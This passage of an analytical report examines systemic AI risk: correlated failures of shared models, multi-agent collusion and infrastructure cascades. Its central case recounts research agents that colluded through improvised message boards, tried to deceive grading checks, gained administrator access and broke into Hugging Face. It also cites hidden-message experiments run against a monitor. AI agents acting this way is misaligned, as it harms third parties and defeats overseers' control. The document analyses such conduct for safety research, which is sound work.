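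This is the basis for the claim that better individual models can make the whole system less stable, but the claim combines two separate results. More capable models were more similar in the scenarios, and similarity did damage in the market when the shared information was false. Three models are too few to show that markets become less stable as the models in them improve. The false comments also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the traders followed instructions. The random traders never read the comments, whereas human traders might have believed them too.

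Shared information caused the damage in that market, and a wider choice of models would not necessarily have prevented it. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reached a related conclusion by simulating AI agents that manage many clients' savings. When the agents were split among AI providers in the same proportions as today's consumer chatbot market, their opinions were only as varied as those of about two independent investors. But spreading the clients across more providers made almost no difference to the worst market-wide selling. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the heavy selling came from automatic rules that cut every client's risk at the same moment. Varying those rules, spreading trades over several days and adding a circuit breaker together reduced the selling by 63%.

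Concentration still increased the damage from a compromised provider in Kohli's model, to almost six times what it would have been in a market with many equal providers. Kohli is an independent researcher and these are simulations, but the results suggest that a shared model can expose many services to one fault without being the main reason they all act at the same time.

### Two failures of shared components

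Nobody has documented a large failure caused by a shared AI model, so the best evidence on scale comes from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its program on customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required the program to check 21 values when it received only 20, and computers crashed when the program looked for the 21st. Earlier tests had accepted anything as the 21st value, so they never exposed the fault.

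The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, GeekWire reported, but many of them ran critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports interruptions at 759 American hospitals. The outage was an almost pure common-cause failure, since no computer crashed because another had.

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026 began with a shared fault and then cascaded. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a defect in the servers through which users reach its email service, Exchange Online. The defect had been there since July but caused no trouble until maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to others with the same defect. In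 less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were down, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and reached more than 70 countries. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports cancelled operations in British hospitals, disrupted courts in Asia and an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group of about $7 billion in losses. If that estimate is roughly right, an accidental fault in one company's servers cost several times the $1 billion threshold in American state AI laws. Those laws would not have covered the outage, and Microsoft said that AI played no part in it.

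The halt to American flight departures the next day had a separate cause. Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) reports that officials blamed overloaded telecommunications equipment and found no link to Microsoft.

### Whether one repair can serve everyone

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the developer can watch it closely, find a fault once and correct it for every customer. A hundred separate models would need a hundred teams to do the same work, and many of those teams would be small and slow. This is a good argument for sharing, and both outages test it.

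CrowdStrike found its error quickly, but the crashed computers could not download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that most organisations had to fix their machines by hand, one at a time. About 99% of installations of the affected program were running again by July 29, ten days after the outage. An AI model in its developer's own data centre should be easier to repair, because the developer can replace it without touching customers' machines.

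Microsoft, too, controlled its own servers, but recovery still took almost a day. The company's usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five recovery steps for each server, including two restarts. Servers that came back too early received a backlog of traffic and failed again.

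Gradual release is more likely to catch faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike now sends new material to a small group of computers first, which would probably have caught the 2024 fault because it crashed machines almost at once. Microsoft released its defective change gradually over several weeks without noticing the defect. A blind spot in an AI model is more likely to resemble Microsoft's defect, because the model keeps giving fluent answers and the errors appear only in unusual situations. A central repair can also introduce a new shared fault, because everyone receives the same change. Microsoft's defect was itself introduced by a fix.

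Having a different system available helped some services recover. Microsoft runs two gateways of different design, and Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that Teams and several other services moved to the unaffected one and returned early. Exchange Online could not switch. But the backup arrangement also contributed to the outage, because a routine move of Teams traffic between the gateways about 15 hours earlier had added to the load that triggered it. AI services that all switch to the same second model could similarly overload it.

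In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model. They measure the harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how widely it spreads. When many agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. Detecting a fault afterwards does not lower that level if the harm is irreversible. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance.

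Part of that conclusion depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. But a bank can make some large payments reversible by holding them for an hour. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem. Their point about attackers depends less on the assumption about review. If one flaw works against every service built on a model, the reward for finding it grows with the number of services, while the effort needed to find it may hardly change.

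So the promise of a single repair is most convincing when a fault becomes apparent quickly and people can undo the damage. It is much weaker when a fault lies dormant or causes harm before anyone notices.

### What data would settle the question

Basic facts are missing, including which essential services run on which models. An electricity regulator would need to know which models suppliers and their subcontractors use. It would also need records of what each service forecast or decided, when, and what turned out to be correct. It could then calculate how strongly the services' errors are correlated on ordinary days and, separately, during storms, heatwaves or market shocks. For a thousand fleets, knowing only that the correlation is below 0.1 is of little use, because the combined error could be 316 MW or nearly 3,200 MW.

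No single company can collect all this. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that interactions between agents can cause failures that no one organisation's controls can address. Ross and colleagues want audits of whole populations of models for this reason. Companies would be reluctant to hand over client records, but Kohli shows that the necessary statistics are sums, which encryption and a little added noise can protect while keeping them useful when there are many clients.

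Records alone would not separate the effect of a shared model from that of shared data or similar automatic rules. Operators could separate them by running the same services in a realistic simulation and changing only the model, then only the information, then only the rules. Incident reports could also help if they included how many services a fault reached, how long it had been dormant and how long each customer took to recover. If joint errors stayed rare under stress and repairs reached customers before serious harm, the resilience view would be better supported. If services that worked independently on ordinary days failed together in a heatwave, years of good average performance would have been poor evidence of safety.

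## How groups of AI agents fail to coordinate, or coordinate against instructions

AI agents can also cause harm through the way they interact, even when none of them is faulty. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together well. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete or to check one another. The best-documented case so far, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, was mostly collusion but also involved a good deal of miscoordination.

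### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues say two agents have the same goal only if they win or lose as a team. Agents competing for a prize only one can win have different goals. Even agents with the same goal may follow sensible rules that conflict. To show this, the researchers trained two versions of GPT-3.5 to drive. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the US, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Pairs of models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. Because the researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, the result doesn't show how often real agents would. But it does show that training that improves each agent for its own setting can make a mixed group perform worse.

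Conflict covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for the others. It includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. In GovSim, a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. With the best of the 15 models tested, the shared resource survived in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

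One example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which in 2017 began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% where only two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues think the programs learned to avoid undercutting one another, although exactly how that happened cannot be determined from higher margins alone. The case suggests that systems much simpler than today's agents can collude without secret messages and without their owners intending it.

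Better AI should reduce miscoordination, because capable agents with a common goal can talk to one another and agree on a plan. It may not help with the other two problems and could make them worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing interests that clash with other people's.

Private information is one of the main reasons AI agents fail to coordinate. Suppose a fuel supplier's agent has a spare barrel that will otherwise go to waste. It estimates a 70% chance that a hospital's agent would pay $100 and a 30% chance that it would pay only $60. Asking $60 guarantees a sale, but asking $100 earns $70 on average, so the supplier's agent asks $100. Three times in ten there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one. The hospital's agent could say that $60 is its limit, but it would have a reason to say so even if it were untrue, so even a more capable supplier's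 agent would ask $100.

Two of the other risk factors listed by Hammond and colleagues contributed to the Hugging Face attack: rewards for bad habits, and groups that develop aims or abilities of their own.

### Why tests of single agents miss these failures

Each specialised driver would have passed a test in its own country, and the failure arose only when the two were paired. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of services grows. Twenty services form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

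Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that most safeguards govern only how one model responds to one input from one person. When models talk to each other, one model's output becomes the next one's input, and the second model may treat a stray suggestion as an instruction. An AI supervisor helps less if it runs on the same model as the agents it supervises and shares their errors. Bisconti and colleagues want developers to measure groups directly, for example by timing how long an error takes to reach half the agents. Their paper is conceptual, and they have not yet tested these measures.

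A few experiments have tested groups of AI models. In one that Hammond and colleagues report, researchers asked one model to hide a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 never succeeded. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measured their ability to hide messages, not their inclination to do so. In another experiment, agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation towards conflict, even from a neutral start.

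These models were long out of date by 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Much better evidence about them comes from an accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, each published a detailed account of the incident on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's was a technical report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and written reasoning, mostly from July 7 to 13.

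The behaviour began two months earlier, during training, with ordinary office and research tasks. On May 8 OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not open. On May 12 another agent, which lacked a file of protein data, left a note in a shared software store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own, using the store as a message board.

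OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board during a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, a small case of overusing a shared resource. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and replaced the store, which erased the messages, but its incident managers did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on July 7.

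Tens of thousands of agents then took ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help in the new store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

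The agent that asked for help was probably right about its task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, because OpenAI had not set up any check on how answers were obtained. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that grading software would run such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive the imagined check, and they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how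 the check worked.

Early on July 11, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and others then used it too. The share of agents on the board involved rose from about 20% to over 90%, mostly within hours. In total, about 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 of the production units that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some other private data.

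Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20, nine days after the break-in and twelve days after the first message on the new board, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. A July 19 alert about OpenAI's own systems led to this discovery. Agents running on another unreleased model had regained administrator access there, using material left behind by earlier agents.

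The main consequences were stolen data and the work of investigation and repair. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, began a full rebuild of the affected computing cluster and stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible. The company reports no effect on its customers' data.

### How well the agents worked together

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some required an agent to risk its own task. For example, the agents could learn what the grading software did after a submission only if one of them submitted its answer, and that agent would then be shut down and gain nothing from the discovery. Some agents volunteered for such experiments, and others recruited agents whose computing budgets had nearly run out. One agent with a large budget left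 hesitated to end its run early but agreed after others urged it to.

This is almost the reverse of GovSim, where agents took too much for themselves. METR saw no agents free-riding on others' work, and only a few explicit trades. The agents in July nearly all ran on the same model and had the same goal, to find a way to pass tasks they could not solve, so they were closer to a team than to rivals. They also often understood one another's cryptic messages at once, which METR suggests may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

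But the agents often coordinated badly. One announced a risky step, invited objections and waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By July 13 the group had not achieved its main aim of finding a general way to deceive the grading software. If the agents had tested their assumption about grading, they would have had no reason to attack anyone.

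The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and sometimes described the behaviour too charitably. They labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the grading software, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

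### A dangerous group or a badly run test

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". In this view, groups of agents can develop dangerous behaviour that safeguards on individual agents miss. Others, including Vishal Misra, mainly blame poor security and badly chosen rewards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identifies gaps in the company's monitoring and governance.

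Much of the evidence supports the second reading. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared place to write, switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and let the test continue after the alert in June. The research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both increased during one of the model's training runs.

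OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. A separate AI reviewer, which OpenAI offers to customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These are the company's own results, but they are good evidence that the same behavior would be far less likely in an ordinary product.

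Bad security explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face, but it explains less about why so many of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and refused to take part, but hundreds of others carried on, so its refusal did not change the outcome. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to some data, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents to approve or veto it. Testing that agent alone would have shown its hesitation, but not what happens when it hands the decision to a group.

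Replacing the store did not end the behaviour either, since agents had a new message board within about two days of the old one disappearing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in commercial use, made up about 5% of the attackers, although it was running without its usual safety classifiers.

The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring for a large group than for a single agent. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding and sharing a way to break in. If safeguards cut that to 0.01% and a company runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one still finds and shares a way in is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. These numbers are invented, but the attack did depend on a few discoveries that spread to the other agents. The outcome then depends on whether the other agents use the discovery, and we can't determine that from OpenAI's figure for a model's tendency to break in.

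So poor security and bad incentives better explain why the attack began and why nobody stopped it, while the agents' readiness to help one another explains much of its size. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Fortune (2026) quoted Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits METR's later account of the motives.

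Tests also went wrong at organisations other than OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. METR mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. These reports make it harder to blame the failures on one company's mistakes, but tests of hacking ability are still an unusual setting.

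### What ordinary use could reveal

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same impossible and solvable tasks with and without a shared place to write. They would also compare the group with a single agent that has the same total computing budget. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the research model itself because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access. METR was never able to run the model.

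The Decoder lists other questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. Both were outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

Records from commercial products would be even more informative. Agents in ordinary use also run into missing files, broken links and impossible tasks, which is how the behaviour at OpenAI started. Developers could publish how often agents contact others without permission while the normal safeguards are on, and whether this becomes more common as more agents share a system. If the rate stays close to zero even in large groups, the incident was mainly a badly run test. If it rises with group size even after developers have repaired their training and security, safeguards designed for single agents are missing something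 important.

Much depends on whether agents from different developers would join in. The agents in July had one developer and a common aim, whereas the services that run a city's power, hospitals and transport have different owners and often competing interests. They might cooperate less readily, which would make them less likely to attack anyone together but more likely to end up in the kind of conflict that emptied GovSim's lakes. If margins rise in markets where rival sellers adopt AI agents, as they did at German petrol stations, that would be an early sign that agents with different owners can also learn to cooperate at other people's expense.

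## How failures spread through infrastructure that AI helps to run

A wrong decision by one AI service in a power grid or a water system usually does limited damage by itself. The total harm depends on whether the rest of the network absorbs the mistake or passes it on. Engineers studied cascading failures long before infrastructure used AI, and most of their theory applies whether a storm, a technician or an AI service causes the first failure. AI increases the risk if it leads operators to run networks closer to their limits, or if it gives a single decision a much larger effect.

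### How much authority AI has

Most AI in infrastructure still advises people. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) lists possible uses in electricity, such as forecasting demand and prices, spotting unusual readings and finding cheaper ways to distribute power. The working paper, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, cites April 2024 guidelines in which the US Department of Homeland Security noted that AI already had support functions in critical infrastructure and expected it to take on more complex ones.

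When software forecasts electricity demand, someone in a control room still decides what to do. Software that charges a fleet of home batteries controls thousands of devices without anyone approving each action. The grid company may have no say either, because its customers own the batteries. Water companies use AI to forecast demand and find leaks, and at some treatment plants software adjusts pumps or the air supply within limits set by staff. In air traffic, software predicts congestion and arrival times, but human controllers still give pilots their instructions.

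A controller who receives 200 recommendations an hour from an AI service has 18 seconds to consider each. If she accepts nearly all of them, the service is in effect making the decisions, even though she has the formal authority.

### Why a network can survive two losses and collapse at three

Suppose ten identical power lines together carry 800 units of electricity into a city. Each line carries 80 units and can carry 100 before its protection equipment switches it off. If a tree knocks out one line, the city still draws 800 units, so the other nine lines carry about 89 each. After a second failure, the remaining eight carry 100 each, which is their limit. After a third, the remaining seven carry about 114 each and are all overloaded. When one of them switches off, the other six have to carry about 133 each, and the load per line keeps rising with each loss until all the lines are out of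 service.

If *N* lines each normally carry a load *L* and can carry at most *C*, then after *k* failures each remaining line carries *NL*/(*N* − *k*). The remaining lines hold as long as *k* is no larger than *N*(1 − *L*/*C*), which here is 10 × (1 − 0.8), or 2. So *m*, the number of further failures each failure causes, changes from zero for the first two losses to seven for the third. An operator who had seen the city lose two lines without an outage would have little reason to expect this.

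Spare capacity costs money, so the company is always under pressure to use it. If each line normally carries 70 units, the network can lose three lines without overloading the rest, but at 90 units it can lose only one. Raising the load from 80 to 90 units per line delivers 12.5% more electricity through the same lines, and an AI service with accurate forecasts can make that look safe. But if the forecast is too low one evening and each line is carrying 95 units, losing one line overloads the other nine. Forecasts from a shared model may all be too low on the same evening.

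Operators can stop the collapse by cutting off some customers. After the third failure, they need to reduce the city's demand from 800 units to 700. This cuts power to one customer in eight and brings the seven remaining lines back to their limit. If the operators wait until a fourth line fails, they have to cut 200 units instead of 100. Fast automatic action is most valuable here, and power grids have used simple rules to disconnect customers automatically for decades.

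In a real grid, electricity divides among the available routes according to their electrical properties, so one line can overload while its neighbour has spare capacity. An overloaded line may take some minutes to fail, which gives people time to act. Grid operators commonly plan for the loss of any one major component, which protects the grid against most accidents but not against several failures at once.

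### When two networks disable each other

The ten lines depend only on one another. A real grid also needs communications for control, and communications need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out how this mutual dependence affects a system's strength. *Nature* published the final version in 2010, and the idea has shaped the field since.

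Their model joins two networks of equal size, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also stops working if it is cut off from the main body of its own network. When some stations fail at random, their computers stop too. Losing those computers cuts others off from the main body of the communications network, so those also stop, along with their stations. That splits the power network further, and the process repeats until nothing more fails. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, gives an example in which one failed power station leads to a blackout across more than half of the system.

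Networks with more links per node can survive more failures. If each node in a randomly connected network has *k* links on average, a single network breaks into small, disconnected pieces when the share of nodes that survive the first failures drops below 1/*k*. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.45/*k*. With an average of four links per node, random failures would have to remove 75% of the nodes to break up a single network, but removing about 39% is enough to break up the pair.

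Interdependent networks also collapse abruptly, whereas an isolated network declines gradually, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). For a coupled pair of networks with four links per node, the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues imply that about 31% of the nodes still work just before the threshold and almost none just after it. Statistics from years without a collapse would give little warning of such a drop.

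Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected hubs make random failures less harmful in a single network but can make them more harmful in a coupled pair. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. For the same average number of links, a network with large hubs also has more weakly connected nodes, which drop out easily.

Close to the threshold, the collapse passes back and forth between the networks many times before it ends, so a system only just past its limit may fail slowly enough for people to intervene. The model also leaves out repair crews, batteries and diesel generators, each of which can keep one network running without the other for hours or days. It leaves out the benefits of communications as well. An operator who can see and control the whole grid can cut demand in time, which may prevent more cascades than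 the extra dependence causes.

But mutual dependence can cause trouble in practice. During a severe frost in Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to the state's power stations, which then had less fuel. The frost did most of the damage, but failures in each network worsened those in the other.

AI services can add dependencies of this kind without any new physical connection. Suppose a grid's control room uses demand forecasts from a distant data centre that runs on the same grid. Losing the forecasts is a nuisance if the staff can manage without them for a day. But if the people who knew how have retired, the grid now depends on the data centre, as in the model. Nobody will have recorded the change, because the contract and the equipment are the same as before.

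### RAND's simulated grid

To study how a grid would perform as more of its operators adopted AI, Tapia and colleagues adapted a mathematical game that Wang and co-authors published in 2020. Some players are generators, which choose how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. The others are load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers and earn more by supplying more. Every player's payoff includes a large penalty for any mismatch between total production and consumption, so each has a reason to help balance the grid. A single score, called social welfare, combines the benefits, the costs and the penalty.

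At each step of the game, one randomly chosen operator can change its plan, unless a communications fault has cut it off. The probability that it picks a given action is proportional to exp(*Tu*), where *u* is the action's payoff and *T* measures how strongly the operator favours the best option. If *Tu* is higher by 2 for one action than for another, the operator is about seven times as likely to pick the better action, so it makes bad choices only occasionally.

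Tapia and colleagues gave AI-enabled operators one of four advantages at a time. In the first version, AI-enabled operators could consider every possible action, while ordinary operators considered only actions close to their current one. In the others, AI-enabled operators acted more often, lost their connection half as often, or chose the best option more reliably. The researchers tested each version with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled operators of each type, and also with AI among only the generators or only the aggregators. They ran every set-up 50 times, for 1,000 steps per run.

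Problems appeared only with the wider action space. The grid did best when AI-enabled operators were a minority. With one AI-enabled operator of each type, the score climbed slowly towards its highest level, close to zero. With three of each (one sentence in the paper gives this number as six), it got there faster and was fairly stable. With more AI-enabled operators, the score rose faster still, but more runs then fell towards a much worse level, around −4.5 million.

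The apparent reason is that an operator free to choose any action can make a very large mistake. If a generator suddenly halves its output, the next operator to act may be unable to compensate because it is an aggregator when the grid needs a generator, has reached its own limits, or makes a mistake as well. Ordinary operators also made mistakes, but they could change their previous plan only slightly, so others could soon compensate. When too many operators were powerful, there weren't enough ordinary ones to correct the errors.

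To check this explanation, the researchers restricted AI-enabled operators to small steps and left their other advantages in place. The grid then settled at about −970,000 without the large falls. This was much better than −4.5 million but well below the roughly −15,000 it reached with one AI-enabled operator of each type. In this model, restricting all the AI-enabled operators closed about four-fifths of the gap between those two results.

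In the original game, every operator could choose from all actions. Tapia and colleagues kept that rule for AI-enabled operators and restricted the others, to represent human caution and limited time. As AI spreads through their grid, the game therefore turns back into the original one. The simulation is evidence about the danger of large, occasionally mistaken actions in a system with no central coordinator, but it doesn't show that AI makes such mistakes more often than people do. Because the researchers gave operators one advantage at a time, it also doesn't show whether better judgement would make a wide choice of actions safe.

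The replication was imperfect too. Like Wang and co-authors, Tapia and colleagues found a stable state near −4.5 million, but they also found a much better one near zero that the earlier work did not. They suggest that different starting conditions or parameters could explain this. If the better state is a product of their own implementation, the fall from it may be too. The game also has no lines that can overload, so it cannot produce the collapse in the ten-line example. RAND released the study as a working paper without formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues call for tests with other algorithms before anyone generalises from one. The result justifies testing how much freedom AI services in a grid should have, but it is too weak to support a rule about what share of operators may use AI.

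### The American ground stop of November 13, 2026

The clearest recent example of a failure spreading through infrastructure began with a routine repair. On the afternoon of November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, had been replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The new line required a router to translate between the older and newer parts of the network.

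The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on December 1 how the failure happened, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. A technician had tried to install the router on October 21, failed and suspended the work. When he tried again on November 13, a fault in the main fibre line, which he did not know about, prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread from the backup copper line across the network.

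The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The new routers coped with it. Burke's *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026) reports, from an interview with the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, that the trouble was in old Cisco routers. According to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), these dated from 2001 and the FAA should have replaced them in 2006. As they became unstable, radar and radio signals began to cut in and out at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and then at several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the problem affected both primary and backup lines.

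A second site may have added to the flood. A replacement router that L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also malfunctioned that day. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked both sites. Technicians switched off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

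The network never failed completely. Controllers used the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked to safely land the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. The FAA chose to stop departures because it could no longer rely on its data, so the final step in the cascade was a human decision that worked much like a circuit breaker. The stop prevented a small risk of many deaths but was certain to cause large disruption. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though not all were because of the stop. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* cites a lower count of 9,132 from the tracking company FlightAware. The total over the following days passed 18,000.

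By early December the parties still disagreed about who was to blame. L3Harris attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford's preliminary finding was a bad installation. Duffy told the Senate on December 2 that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network adequately. But ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) also quotes him admitting that the government should have supervised its contractor far better. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which welcomed the inquiry. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new routers, says that its device worked as the installer had configured it.

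Despite the quarrel, these accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* describes an unnecessary router setting, switched on by default, that apparently exposed the incompatibility. The setting, the faulty fibre, the copper backup and the old routers each mattered, and the flood might not have spread if any one of them had been different. Investigators have published the rate of messages and the number of centres affected, but not how many routers failed or in what order. Without that information, nobody can calculate *m* or tell how much of the damage spread from one old router to the next and how much came directly from the two sites.

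AI does not appear to have played any part. The day after the stop, Bedford told reporters that there was no current evidence of a link, according to Stempler's *Sean Duffy says 'incompetence' or 'faulty router' behind FAA's nationwide ground stop*, and nothing at either hearing in December pointed to one. The incident is therefore not direct evidence about the reliability of AI services. It does support one part of the interaction view, the expectation that combinations nobody tested will cause large failures. It also shows that a network of very old equipment can itself fail, although the resilience view might count such a network as protection against new kinds of fault.

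### Safeguards and what they cost

Of the possible safeguards, RAND's simulation most directly supports a limit on how far an AI service can change production or demand in one step. Such limits are easy to build in, but they slow the grid's response and reduce the benefit of good decisions. They can also prevent a large enough response in an emergency. After the third failure in the ten-line example, someone has to cut 100 units at once. A service that may cut only 50 would leave seven lines carrying 107 each, which is still too much. Operators can approve some large protective actions in advance, but each approval adds a large action that the service might take by mistake. Tapia and colleagues also suggest using AI only in non-critical parts of the grid, which gives up its benefits where they may be greatest.

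Manual fallback worked well in Canada in January 2023, when a computer failure interrupted the safety notices that pilots receive before a flight. Staff sent the notices by fax and telephone, and flights continued. On the same day, a separate failure in the equivalent American system led the FAA to stop departures for about 90 minutes. *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* (Schaper, 2023) reports more than 1,300 cancellations.

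People can take over from a computer if the task is small enough. They can send safety notices by fax, but they can't balance a national grid from second to second by telephone. In September 2025, when a telecommunications failure hit the two main airports in Dallas, the FAA found another way to release flights. An American Airlines executive called it extremely slow, and the airline cancelled more than 530 flights that day, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. To maintain a manual fallback, a company has to keep paying trained staff to practise a job that the software normally does. Once the software has worked well for a few years, the company is likely to cut this cost first.

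Separate networks can stop a fault from spreading if they really are separate. In Dallas, damage to two fibre cables took out both the primary and the secondary data path. In the American failure of January 2023, according to unnamed people familiar with the review cited in Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error*, one damaged file corrupted both the main system and its backup. In November 2026, the flood reached both the primary and backup lines. A backup gives little protection if it shares a file, a route, a network or an AI model with the system it backs up.

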